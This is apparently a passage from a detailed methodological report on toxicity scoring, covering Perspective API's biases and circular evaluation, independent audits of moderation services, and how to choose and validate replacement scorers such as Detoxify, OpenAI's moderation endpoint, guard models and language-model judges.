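A filter can do harm while barely changing a model's loss. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on a model's outputs accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. With *ε* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject 99% of the texts about female actors and hardly change the loss on those texts. Detecting this would require counting how often the model still wrote about female actors.

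The same paper used the unfiltered model to continue tweets in both dialects. The toxicity probability was 0.72 after AAE tweets and 0.59 after white-aligned ones, while people gave the continuations nearly equal average toxicity ratings (0.11 and 0.10). This suggests, though not conclusively, that Perspective exaggerated the difference. The first pair of figures depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the second on an average. With only 100 continuations per dialect, the human ratings could also have missed a real gap of several percentage points.

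### When one tool filters the data and grades the model

If Perspective wrongly gives high scores to harmless text about gay people, a filter based on those scores removes that text from the training data. The trained model then writes less of it and gets lower toxicity scores from Perspective, so the filter's mistake makes the model appear safer. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that it affects much of the field, because researchers used Perspective to label data, filter it and then grade the resulting models.

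The results in *RealToxicityPrompts* have this problem. The table shows GPT-2's toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts under three treatments.

| Treatment | What guided it | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.48 |
| Blocking swear words and slurs | A word list | 0.43 |
| Further training on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores | Perspective | 0.23 |

Training on low-scoring documents may well be the better method, but the table can't show how much better, because Perspective was used both to select those documents and to score the results.

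Welbl and colleagues say they filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test. To filter outputs, they used a separate BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and score them. However, they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, whose labels come from the same scheme as Perspective's, so it could still share Perspective's mistakes.

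Hartmann and colleagues say that their case for the loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. An experiment could test it directly by filtering the same data with two unrelated scorers, training a model on each version and grading both models with both scorers and with people who don't know which model wrote what. Invented results might look like this:

| Share of outputs judged toxic | By scorer A | By scorer B | By people |
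|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Filtered with scorer A | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Filtered with scorer B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

If each filtered model did best with the scorer that filtered its data, while people found no difference between the two models, that would be good evidence of circularity. If the same model did better with both scorers and with people, its advantage would probably be real. The experimenters should also ask AAE speakers and members of the groups named in the removed documents to read a sample of them, to estimate how many were harmless.

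False positives on identity words explain one existing result more simply than circularity does. In that study, after strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs with very high Perspective scores to be harmless. In the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. One author read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

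Under the misclassification formula, the share of flags that are false positives rises as the true rate of toxic text falls, even without a loop. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, 62% of flags are correct when the true rate is 2%, but only 14% are correct when it is 0.2%. The observed flag rate falls only from 2.6% to 1.2%, about half, although the true rate has fallen tenfold. Further work to lower the score would then mostly remove harmless text.

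### When a biased score can still rank models

A biased score can put models in the right order if the bias affects them all equally. When two models' outputs have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, the formula gives

observed difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference.

If the scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.4 points. The order stays the same as long as the scorer flags harmful texts more often than harmless ones.

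Welbl and colleagues found some support for this. Across their detoxification methods, average Perspective scores and average human ratings mostly rose and fell together. The conditions were favourable because all the models were variants of one design and continued prompts from the same collection. *RealToxicityPrompts* also reports that toxicity scores had similar correlations with AAE in unprompted text from three models (0.15, 0.15 and 0.12). This is weaker support because correlations can be similar even when false positive rates differ.

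Even a small difference in false positive rates can reverse a ranking when toxic outputs are rare. Suppose 2% of Model A's outputs and 1% of Model B's are toxic, and sensitivity is 80% for both. If the false positive rate is 1% for A and 2.5% for B, the observed rates are 2.6% and 3.3%, so B looks worse even though it is safer. Shen and colleagues measured false positive rates that differed by 35 percentage points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Close rankings are especially suspect, since an update to Perspective reordered many models in HELM.

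The assumption of equal bias is most plausible when two versions of one model answer the same prompts. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), for example, uses Perspective to check whether a method for making a model's answers more varied also makes them more toxic or profane. Even then, more varied answers might include more slang or identity terms. A researcher can check for unequal bias by labelling harmless outputs from each version and comparing the false positive rates. With 600 harmless outputs from each, the difference between rates of 1% and 2.5% would barely exceed its margin of error.

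Bias in the scores distorts comparisons between groups even when it is the same for every model. If the bias raises every model's score by 0.1 when the prompt says "Muslims" instead of "Christians", the models may still be ranked correctly for each group, but all of them will look more hostile to Muslims than they are.

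## Running an independent audit

Google employees ran most of the identity-term tests of Perspective. They published unflattering results, but readers could not tell which tests they had left out. In an independent audit, people outside the control of the tool's maker design the tests, run them and publish the results.

### Who controls the audit

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts audits by who does the work. First-party audits are done by the developer, second-party audits by a contractor it hires, and third-party audits by an auditor with no contract with the developer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a looser definition of independence, which also includes auditors paid by the audited company under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is the norm in financial auditing.

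Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that an audit may be no better than a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor and also decides the scope and access. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and released the findings through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

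Who pays auditors can change what they report. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. They cite similar findings about car inspections and credit ratings, so the problem probably isn't specific to one industry.

Whoever commissions an audit may also influence the verdict. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model passes as fair if the measured gap between two groups is within a tolerance that the commissioning body sets. A model with a gap of 0.04 would pass if the tolerance were 0.05 but fail if it were 0.03. Auditors should therefore state the tolerance before they start and publish the gap itself.

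University researchers could choose their own tests of Perspective and publish what they found, but they needed Jigsaw's permission to use the service. They had to apply for access, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann et al.) describes Jigsaw's criteria for granting it as opaque. Jigsaw also set the quotas and could change the model during a test.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
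|---|---|---|
| The maker's own tests | Error rates for any version, and the effect of changing the training data | Whether the maker left out unfavourable results |
| Outside queries | How the live service scores chosen texts, and whether groups get different scores | Why the scores differ, and how the service treats texts that nobody tried |
| Model weights | Which internal features affect a score | Why the model learned those features |
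| Training texts, labels and rater instructions | Whether the fault began with the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts | How the finished model scores new text |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least query access, because it shows how the system actually behaves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) stress in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries can reveal a fault but not diagnose it, and that no finite number of queries can prove a system has no faults. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

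If an audit finds that harmless sentences score 0.10 higher in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, the scores alone may not show why. Raters may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have told them to count all swearing as rude, or the training data may have contained too little harmless AAE. An auditor with the training data could ask AAE speakers to relabel a sample. If many labels changed, the developer would need better labels. If few changed, the developer might need more harmless AAE text.

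Outsiders have no clear legal right to that material. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. Google has to comply, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that this duty does not currently apply to Jigsaw.

The Act also requires large platforms to pay for outside audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that a platform may moderate with other companies' components, such as Perspective. The law does not clearly ensure that a platform's auditor is also independent of those suppliers.

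After Perspective closes, auditors will have only archived scores unless Jigsaw releases more material. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* asks Jigsaw to publish the model versions for each language and the instructions it gave to raters.

### Putting five services through the same tests

*Lost in Moderation* is a good example of what an audit can do with queries alone. Its authors, who work at German universities and research institutes, sent more than five million queries in 2024 to Perspective and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. (Google's own service is separate from Perspective.) They ran three experiments:

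- They measured error rates and AUC on four labelled datasets, overall and for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.
- They made counterfactual pairs by swapping 34 terms for these groups with terms for dominant groups, such as "gay" with "straight".
- They estimated how much each word contributed to wrong decisions, then sorted a sample of the errors by hand.

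They ran the first two experiments in March and April, repeated them in June and July, and got consistent results. The table shows Perspective's results in the first experiment.

| Dataset | Kind of text | False positive rate | False negative rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, with mostly implied hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.829 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Written by people, with many stereotypes and implied insults | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.739 |
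| HateXplain | Short and openly hostile | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.702 |
| Civil Comments | Longer comments from news sites | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |

An audit that uses only one dataset can mislead, because Perspective's error rates differ between datasets. Perspective almost never flagged harmless text in ToxiGen and missed most of the hate, but in HateXplain it flagged more than two in five harmless texts and caught most of the hate.

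Much of the difference probably comes from how rude the texts are. ToxiGen's hateful texts tend to avoid slurs and swear words. One, for example, links the amount of melanin in people's skin to their worth, without naming a race. A scorer that responds mainly to rude words will fail to flag most such texts, just as it fails to flag the harmless ones. In HateXplain, harmless posts can also contain swearing or slurs, so the same scorer will flag many of them. Perspective flagged about 13% of all the texts in ToxiGen and more than 60% of those in HateXplain.

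The choice of threshold also affects accuracy. Perspective had a higher AUC on ToxiGen than on HateXplain, but it classified a smaller share of ToxiGen's texts correctly (61.6% against 70.6%). It usually scored ToxiGen's hateful texts higher than the harmless ones, but most texts of both kinds fell below the threshold, which appears to have been 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. On HateXplain, a different threshold would mostly have reduced false positives by adding false negatives, or the reverse.

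Perspective looks best on Civil Comments, partly because the dataset shares a labelling scheme with Perspective's training data. The team also kept only comments on which all the raters agreed, which removed the hardest cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system may score higher on a test if its training included the test's contents or format, and suggests keeping test questions or answers private. It is official guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States and the European Union.

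The same concern applies to part of the second experiment, which used template sentences that Jigsaw's researchers had published years earlier. Even an independent auditor can rely on the maker's test material in this way. Using new sentences and keeping them unpublished until the audit is over would avoid this.

### Results by group

The audit compared groups using pinned AUC, which can hide bias when groups have different mixes of hateful and harmless texts. The team reduced that problem by balancing each group's texts so that half were hateful. The table shows Perspective's results, with a dash where the audit reports no figure.

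| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Disabled | 0.95 | – | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Latino | 0.98 | – | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Perspective did fairly badly on texts about Black people in all three datasets. For Latino people it had its best result on Civil Comments and its worst on ToxiGen, so a single figure for a group can reflect the texts as much as the scorer. The Civil Comments figure for Latino people also comes from only about 130 comments. A low pinned AUC doesn't show whether harmless texts about a group score too high or hateful ones too low.

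In the counterfactual pairs, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service, both in templates and in real posts. In real posts, Perspective tended to score sentences lower when they named Asian or Latino people than when they named white people. This could help explain why it missed hate against Asian and Latino people.

However, some of the swaps are doubtful. The team paired "arabic" with "christian", although one usually describes a language or culture and the other a religion. It also replaced "latino" with "white man", which adds a gendered noun. The audit had no template sentences for disabled people and only 31 pairs from real posts, and Hartmann and colleagues draw no conclusion about this group.

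### Which words and which mistakes

The third experiment used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words in a text. It hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. Suppose a sentence scores 0.10 with both "gay" and "loser" hidden, 0.30 with only "gay" visible, 0.50 with only "loser" visible and 0.90 with both visible. Revealing "gay" before "loser" adds 0.20 and revealing it after adds 0.40, so its contribution is the average, 0.30. The contribution of "loser", calculated the same way, is 0.50, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.80.

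On HateXplain, the words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives included "gay", "loser" and "coward". On ToxiGen they included "queer", "black" and, more surprisingly, "are". The presence of "are" is consistent with the idea, raised by HateCheck's results, that the form "[Group] are ..." itself raises scores. But this is weak evidence, because the 1.2% false positive rate on ToxiGen amounts to fewer than 50 texts.

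SHAP shows which words a score depends on, but not why the model learned to react to them. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on queries often mislead. SHAP also works by hiding words, and the model may score the result oddly because it is unlike normal writing.

Two of the auditors then sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain, looking at the text and the word contributions. The table shows the main categories of false positive, as a share of each service's sample.

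| Coders' judgement | Perspective | Other four services |
|---|---|---|
| Slur used without hate | 23% | 5–16% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 9–35% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 6–9% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 15–27% |
| Dialect | 5% | 1–7% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 0–10% |
| Hateful after all | 13% | 2–10% |
| Unsure | 11% | 9–17% |

Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% for OpenAI, 18% for Google, 20% for Amazon and 27% for Microsoft. Perspective, OpenAI and Amazon had similar false positive rates on HateXplain (42.3%, 41.1% and 44.2%), which supplied nearly all of Perspective's false positives. A larger number of other mistakes therefore doesn't explain why Perspective's share is lower than OpenAI's and Amazon's. Jigsaw's work on identity terms is a plausible reason, though an outside audit can't confirm it.

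The zero for reclaimed slurs is less reassuring. Coders had to decide whether a slur was reclaimed without knowing who wrote the text, so they may have put some reclaimed uses in the first row. HateCheck tested sentences with reclaimed slurs directly, and the identity attack score flagged most of them.

Implicit hate was the largest category of Perspective's false negatives, at 24%. Another 8% referred to the target by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise, and 8% contained positive words that may have lowered the score.

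### How far to trust the audit

The audit doesn't isolate any of Perspective's sub-scores. For each dataset, the team chose the categories of each service that best matched the labels and used the highest value among them. This was reasonable for comparing services with different categories, but nobody can cite the 75.4% as the false negative rate of the identity attack score. Choosing categories by how well they match the labels can also make a service look better than it would to a user who has to choose categories in advance.

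Using the highest of several scores tends to increase false positives. If the identity attack score wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts and the insult score wrongly flags a different 5%, their maximum wrongly flags 10%. Google's service has categories for religion and health as well as insults. If the team's selection included the religion and health categories, that might partly explain why the service flagged up to 99% of a group's harmless texts in ToxiGen.

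The coders agreed only moderately on the type of error. Their kappa was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders would agree on 15% of texts by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed on about 67%. The calculation excluded texts that either coder marked as unsure, so agreement on the whole sample was probably lower. In the final 70% of the sample, only one coder handled each text. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but the gap between 6% and 15–27% is harder to attribute to inconsistent coding.

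Wrong labels in the datasets have only a small effect on the headline figures. The coders judged 13% of Perspective's "false positives" to be hateful. If that share holds for HateXplain and all its unflagged texts are labeled correctly, the false positive rate there falls from 42.3% to about 39%. The coders also judged 11% of the "false negatives" not to be hateful, which by the same method would lower the false negative rate on ToxiGen from 75.4% to about 73%.

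The paper describes every dataset as half hateful, but the error rates and accuracies for HateXplain fit a sample that is about 59% hateful. This difference affects accuracy but not the false positive or false negative rates. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper gives a false negative rate of 33.2%, but the accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply about 54%. Perspective still missed more hate than OpenAI's service did, but the gap may be about half as large as the published rates indicate.

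### How many queries an audit needs

Perspective's standard limit was one query per second, so a million queries took nearly 12 days. The word analysis alone used more than a million queries across the five services. A 20-word text has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of hidden and visible words, so even software that tries only a fraction of them needs many queries per text. Analysing Perspective's and Microsoft's errors took two weeks of continuous requests.

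Measuring error rates takes far fewer queries. An auditor needs about 860 harmless texts to estimate a false positive rate of 10% to within two percentage points. If all the rates were near 10%, estimating both error rates that precisely for eight groups would take about 14,000 queries, or about four hours at Perspective's query limit. NAAIMES advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost in this way when choosing the number of test items.

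Newer methods try to reduce the number further by choosing each query for what it will reveal. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate the difference between a scorer's AUCs for two groups with a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the service a small starting sample that covers both groups.
2. BAFA trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far, within a set tolerance. It pushes one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest.
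3. The two resulting gaps form a range of values that are still plausible.
4. The auditor next queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, since those scores should narrow the range fastest.
5. The process repeats until the range is narrow enough, and the midpoint is the estimate.

For example, if the two models give gaps of 0.02 and 0.10, the estimate is 0.06, plus or minus 0.04. The team compared this approach with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within set categories.

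| System tested | Average error allowed | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a test that suited the method. The classifier ran on the team's own computers and had a large planted gap of about 0.14. With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, the saving was a factor of five or less, and BAFA did worse than simple sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The real gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

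Nobody has published a test of BAFA on Perspective, and it would have saved little time there. At one query per second, 5,956 queries take about 100 minutes. BAFA also needs repeated training on a graphics processor, and the auditor must already have a large pool of texts labelled for harm and for the group they concern. BAFA doesn't reduce the labelling, which often costs more than the queries. It is more useful for services that charge by the query, or for audits that cover many groups and are repeated after every update.

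The plausible range is useful whichever method produces it. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the range runs from 0.03 to 0.07, the auditor can't yet tell whether the system passes. Hartmann and colleagues suggest declaring a violation only when the whole range lies above the limit. They also warn that companies could choose measures on which they do well and present the results as proof of fairness. The texts that BAFA picks are not a random sample, so an auditor can't calculate a false positive rate just by counting the errors among them.

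### When openness attracts criticism

Perspective has a long record of documented faults partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. *Lost in Moderation* compared the documentation of the five services. Only Jigsaw explained where its training data came from, gave specific intended uses and advised users on choosing a threshold. Its model cards were also the only documentation to discuss ethical concerns and known limitations. Unlike Jigsaw, Google and OpenAI published dates for their models.

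Critics could therefore test Jigsaw's claims, reuse its data and quote its own findings of bias. They have less to examine when a company publishes nothing, so a count of critical papers may make that company's product look better than it is.

Running the same tests on every service removes much of this distortion. In the 2024 tests, Perspective had the lowest false positive rate of the five services on both ToxiGen and Civil Comments, so its reputation for flagging harmless text is partly a result of Jigsaw's openness. But it also had the highest false negative rate on ToxiGen and SBIC, the two datasets with the most implicit hate.

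## Choosing and validating a replacement scorer

Anyone who wants to score new text after 31 December 2026 will need another tool. Detoxify is a free set of toxicity models, and OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, an online service much like Perspective. Guard models are language models trained to check text against a written policy. A researcher can also prompt a general-purpose language model to rate the text.

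| Candidate | Construct | Training | Keeping the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's attributes, including identity attack and threat | Comments and labels from Jigsaw's public competitions | The user can download and keep the model |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 categories defined by OpenAI | A private mix of data from the web, partners, users and annotators | The user can request a dated model for as long as OpenAI offers it |
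| Guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | A written policy on hate and other harms | A general language model with further training in moderation | The user can keep the model, but must also save the policy text |
| Prompted language model | Whatever definition the prompt contains | General training, often undisclosed | Possible only if the developer lets users download the model |

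### Detoxify and its inherited labels

Detoxify is the easiest substitute because its scores have nearly the same names as Perspective's. Unitary trained the models on data from three Jigsaw competitions, according to its *Detoxify endpoints*. If Jigsaw's raters often misread AAE as rude, both tools have probably learned the mistake.

The dialect gap in Detoxify's original model, toxic-bert, is widest for the "identity hate" label. *How AI Fails* gives these average scores for 10,000 tweets in each variety of English.

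| Label | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 |

An average of 0.046 could mean that about one AAE tweet in 20 scored close to 1, high enough to cross any normal threshold, and the rest scored close to 0. However, the two sets of tweets do not match in meaning, and nobody checked that they were harmless, so part of the gap may come from what people wrote rather than their dialect.

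Unitary also trained an "unbiased" version on the Civil Comments competition data. The model card, Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta*, reports a score of 0.936 on the competition's combined AUC measure, against 0.947 for the best entry. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports less biased scores for harmless sentences with identity terms, but warns that insults and swear words still raise the score whatever the writer meant, as in "I am tired of writing this stupid essay". The competition measure relies on Jigsaw's labels, so it can't reveal errors in them. *How AI Fails* did not test this version on AAE.

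### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's *Moderation* limits its "hate" category to hatred based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It counts hostility towards other groups, such as chess players, as "harassment". The hate category is closer to most definitions of hate speech than Jigsaw's "negative or hateful comments", although it omits immigration status.

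OpenAI splits threats between two categories, "hate/threatening" for threats against people because of their identity and "harassment/threatening" for other threats. A researcher who wants one threat score has to combine the two scores, for instance by taking the higher. The "violence" category can't substitute for them because it covers any depiction of violence, including one in a news report.

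OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across recall levels. A perfect scorer gets 1, and a random scorer gets a value equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set.

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
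| Hate | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.711 |

The threatening categories may do worse partly because they are rarer, since rarity lowers AUPRC even when AUC stays the same. These figures are therefore not comparable with Perspective's AUCs. They also date from September 2024.

The same document acknowledges that the model may be biased towards some demographic groups. OpenAI tried to reduce this with made-up sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which it labelled hateful when the subject was a group and safe when it was an object, such as a "black blanket". These examples can teach a model to tell a colour from a race, but not that most sentences about Black people are harmless, because every example that names a group is labelled hateful. In the 2024 audit of five services, OpenAI's service missed less implied hate than Perspective but flagged more harmless text on some datasets.

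In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only the name "omni-moderation-latest", because the model under that name can change. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page also lists a dated name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which researchers should use instead. OpenAI warns that upgrades may force users to recalibrate anything that depends on the scores. A dated name helps only until OpenAI withdraws the model, as is now happening with Perspective.

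### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

Guard models check text against a policy that the user can read and sometimes edit. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text breaks a given policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels text safe or unsafe, with a code for one of 14 hazards. On new sentences in the style of HateCheck, the larger Llama Guard 3 detected more hate than Perspective for every group.

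Reclaimed slurs are much harder. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, 100 each for the N-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. By majority vote, they judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

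Agreement between the systems and the annotators was poor. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the N-word it was negative (worse than chance) for nearly every system. Llama Guard 3 mostly gave reclaimed and derogatory posts the same hazard code, the one for hate. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post, but AllenAI had built it to check requests to chatbots. Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.7, ranked near the bottom, so most of the newer systems did at least slightly better.

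Editing ShieldGemma's policy made it only slightly better at separating reclaimed from derogatory posts. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, which lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a system that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1.

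Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison itself. The annotators judged how the slur was used, while a guard model judges the whole post, so the two can differ on a post that reclaims a slur but also insults somebody. The annotators also knew a fact about the post's author that none of the systems received.

### Language models as judges

A prompted language model can follow a researcher's own definition, and recent ones do very well on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.69 for Perspective's identity attack score in 2020. The weakest of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 16% of the cases that quote hate to denounce it, compared with 84% for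 Perspective. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training, and the real improvement could be smaller.

High accuracy did not guarantee equal treatment. Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. For each group *g*, they calculated

excess error(*g*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*e*(*t*, *g*) − average error on template *t* for the other six groups),

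where *n* is the number of templates and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 if it gets it right. The model Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates when they were about women. Its average for the other groups was about 3, so the excess was 27/325, or 8.3 percentage points.

| Model | Excess misses for women | With HateCheck's definition in the prompt |
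|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The fourth model, MiniMax, missed only two of the hateful statements about women. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it did not reduce the gap by a statistically significant amount for any model. The definition does not mention immigration status, and adding it raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations gave this omission as the reason.

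In the templates they missed, the models tended to explain the same sentence differently depending on the group it named. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Its explanations differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates it missed. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but the inconsistent labels are a fault either way.

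GLM did not label one of these sentences, "I really am just going to murder that woman", as hate speech because it interpreted it as an exaggeration about one person. A judge used to detect threats needs a separate question about them, since a threat to kill someone counts whether or not it is motivated by hatred of a group.

Taking a vote among several models would not remove all such errors. All four models were wrong on the same 26 HateCheck cases, when only about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, all the models labelled abuse of an individual or an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech. Sending uncertain cases to people can also miss errors, because MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors.

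Scorers do worse on more varied text. Atil and colleagues ran several on the same 982 texts where Perspective's toxicity score had an accuracy of 0.50. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the study's own labels | 0.79 | 0.82 | about 23% |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.90 | about 33% |
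| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.83 | about 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.85 | about 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.88 | about 41% |

RoBERTa, a small model related to BERT, did as well as much larger models because the team had trained it on about 10,000 texts labelled by the same people. Training a small classifier is therefore a good option for researchers who can afford the labels, and they can keep the model indefinitely. Newer language models may do better than those in the table, which are no longer current. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the scorer and the group targeted, although many groups had fewer than 25 texts.

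The evidence on dialect is weaker. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small language models rate the toxicity of sentences in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The models' ratings fell in the same band as people's only about 49% of the time. Dialectal consistency was much higher, averaging 96%. This is 100% minus the average difference between a model's accuracy on the standard variety and its accuracy on each dialect.

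Equal accuracy across dialects can hide a dialect error, as with HateCheck's accuracy by group, because extra false positives and extra correct flags can cancel out. Software also produced most of the dialect sentences, and the human ratings were of the English originals. Testing a scorer on AAE requires false positive and false negative rates for AAE text, with labels from people who speak it.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues give another reason to run that test in *Rejected Dialects* (2025). They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. These models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on AAE texts than on mainstream English ones, and often preferred the mainstream version. The 4% gap is about preference, so it doesn't measure false positive rates for toxicity, but it suggests that building a scorer from a language model doesn't remove sensitivity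 to dialect.

An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a saved prompt is the best starting point for a study that others should be able to repeat. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend open-weight models over closed services. None of the evidence above is strong enough to justify skipping validation.

### Why agreement with Perspective is the wrong test

The tool whose scores match Perspective's most closely can be the worse choice. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 comments are harmful. Perspective catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 59 of the 980 harmless ones.

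| New scorer | Agreement with Perspective | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision | 100% | 63 |
| Classifies every comment correctly | 93.7% | 0 |

The flawless scorer disagrees with Perspective on exactly the 63 comments that Perspective got wrong. If the 59 false positives among them are mostly comments by gay people or in AAE, choosing the scorer that copies Perspective carries the old bias into the new study. High agreement with Perspective is useful only for continuing an old series of scores, which is a separate problem from measuring harm.

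### A validation procedure

The order of the steps matters because a researcher who has already seen the scores can easily adjust the definition or the threshold to make them look better.

1. **Define the construct.** Write a definition for each sub-score and settle the borderline cases. For threat, these include a victim's report of a threat and a wish that someone else would do harm. For identity attack, list the protected groups and check the list for omissions, given what happened to immigrants in Hy4's results.
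2. **Sample texts from the intended use.** A study of Reddit needs Reddit comments, and an evaluation of a language model needs that model's outputs. Draw a random sample to represent ordinary text, then add texts that name the groups or use the dialects of interest. Record how likely each text was to be chosen, so that the extra texts don't distort overall rates.
3. **Collect the labels.** Members of the groups named should rate the texts about them, and speakers of a dialect should rate texts written in it. Give raters the written definition and as much of the conversation as the study can provide. Keep every rater's answer. A text that three of five raters call an attack is a different case from one that all five do, and a majority vote erases the difference.
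4. **Set the threshold on separate data.** Divide the labelled texts in two. Use one part to choose the threshold and, for a language model, the prompt. Use the other part once, to measure errors. Someone who tries ten prompts on the test texts and reports the best will overstate its accuracy.
5. **Report errors by group and dialect.** Give the false positive and false negative rates for each sub-score, with the number of texts behind each rate. Count unusable answers as well. The judges tested by Faisal and colleagues returned valid output for more than 92% of English texts but far less often in some other languages, and dropping such texts can bias a comparison.
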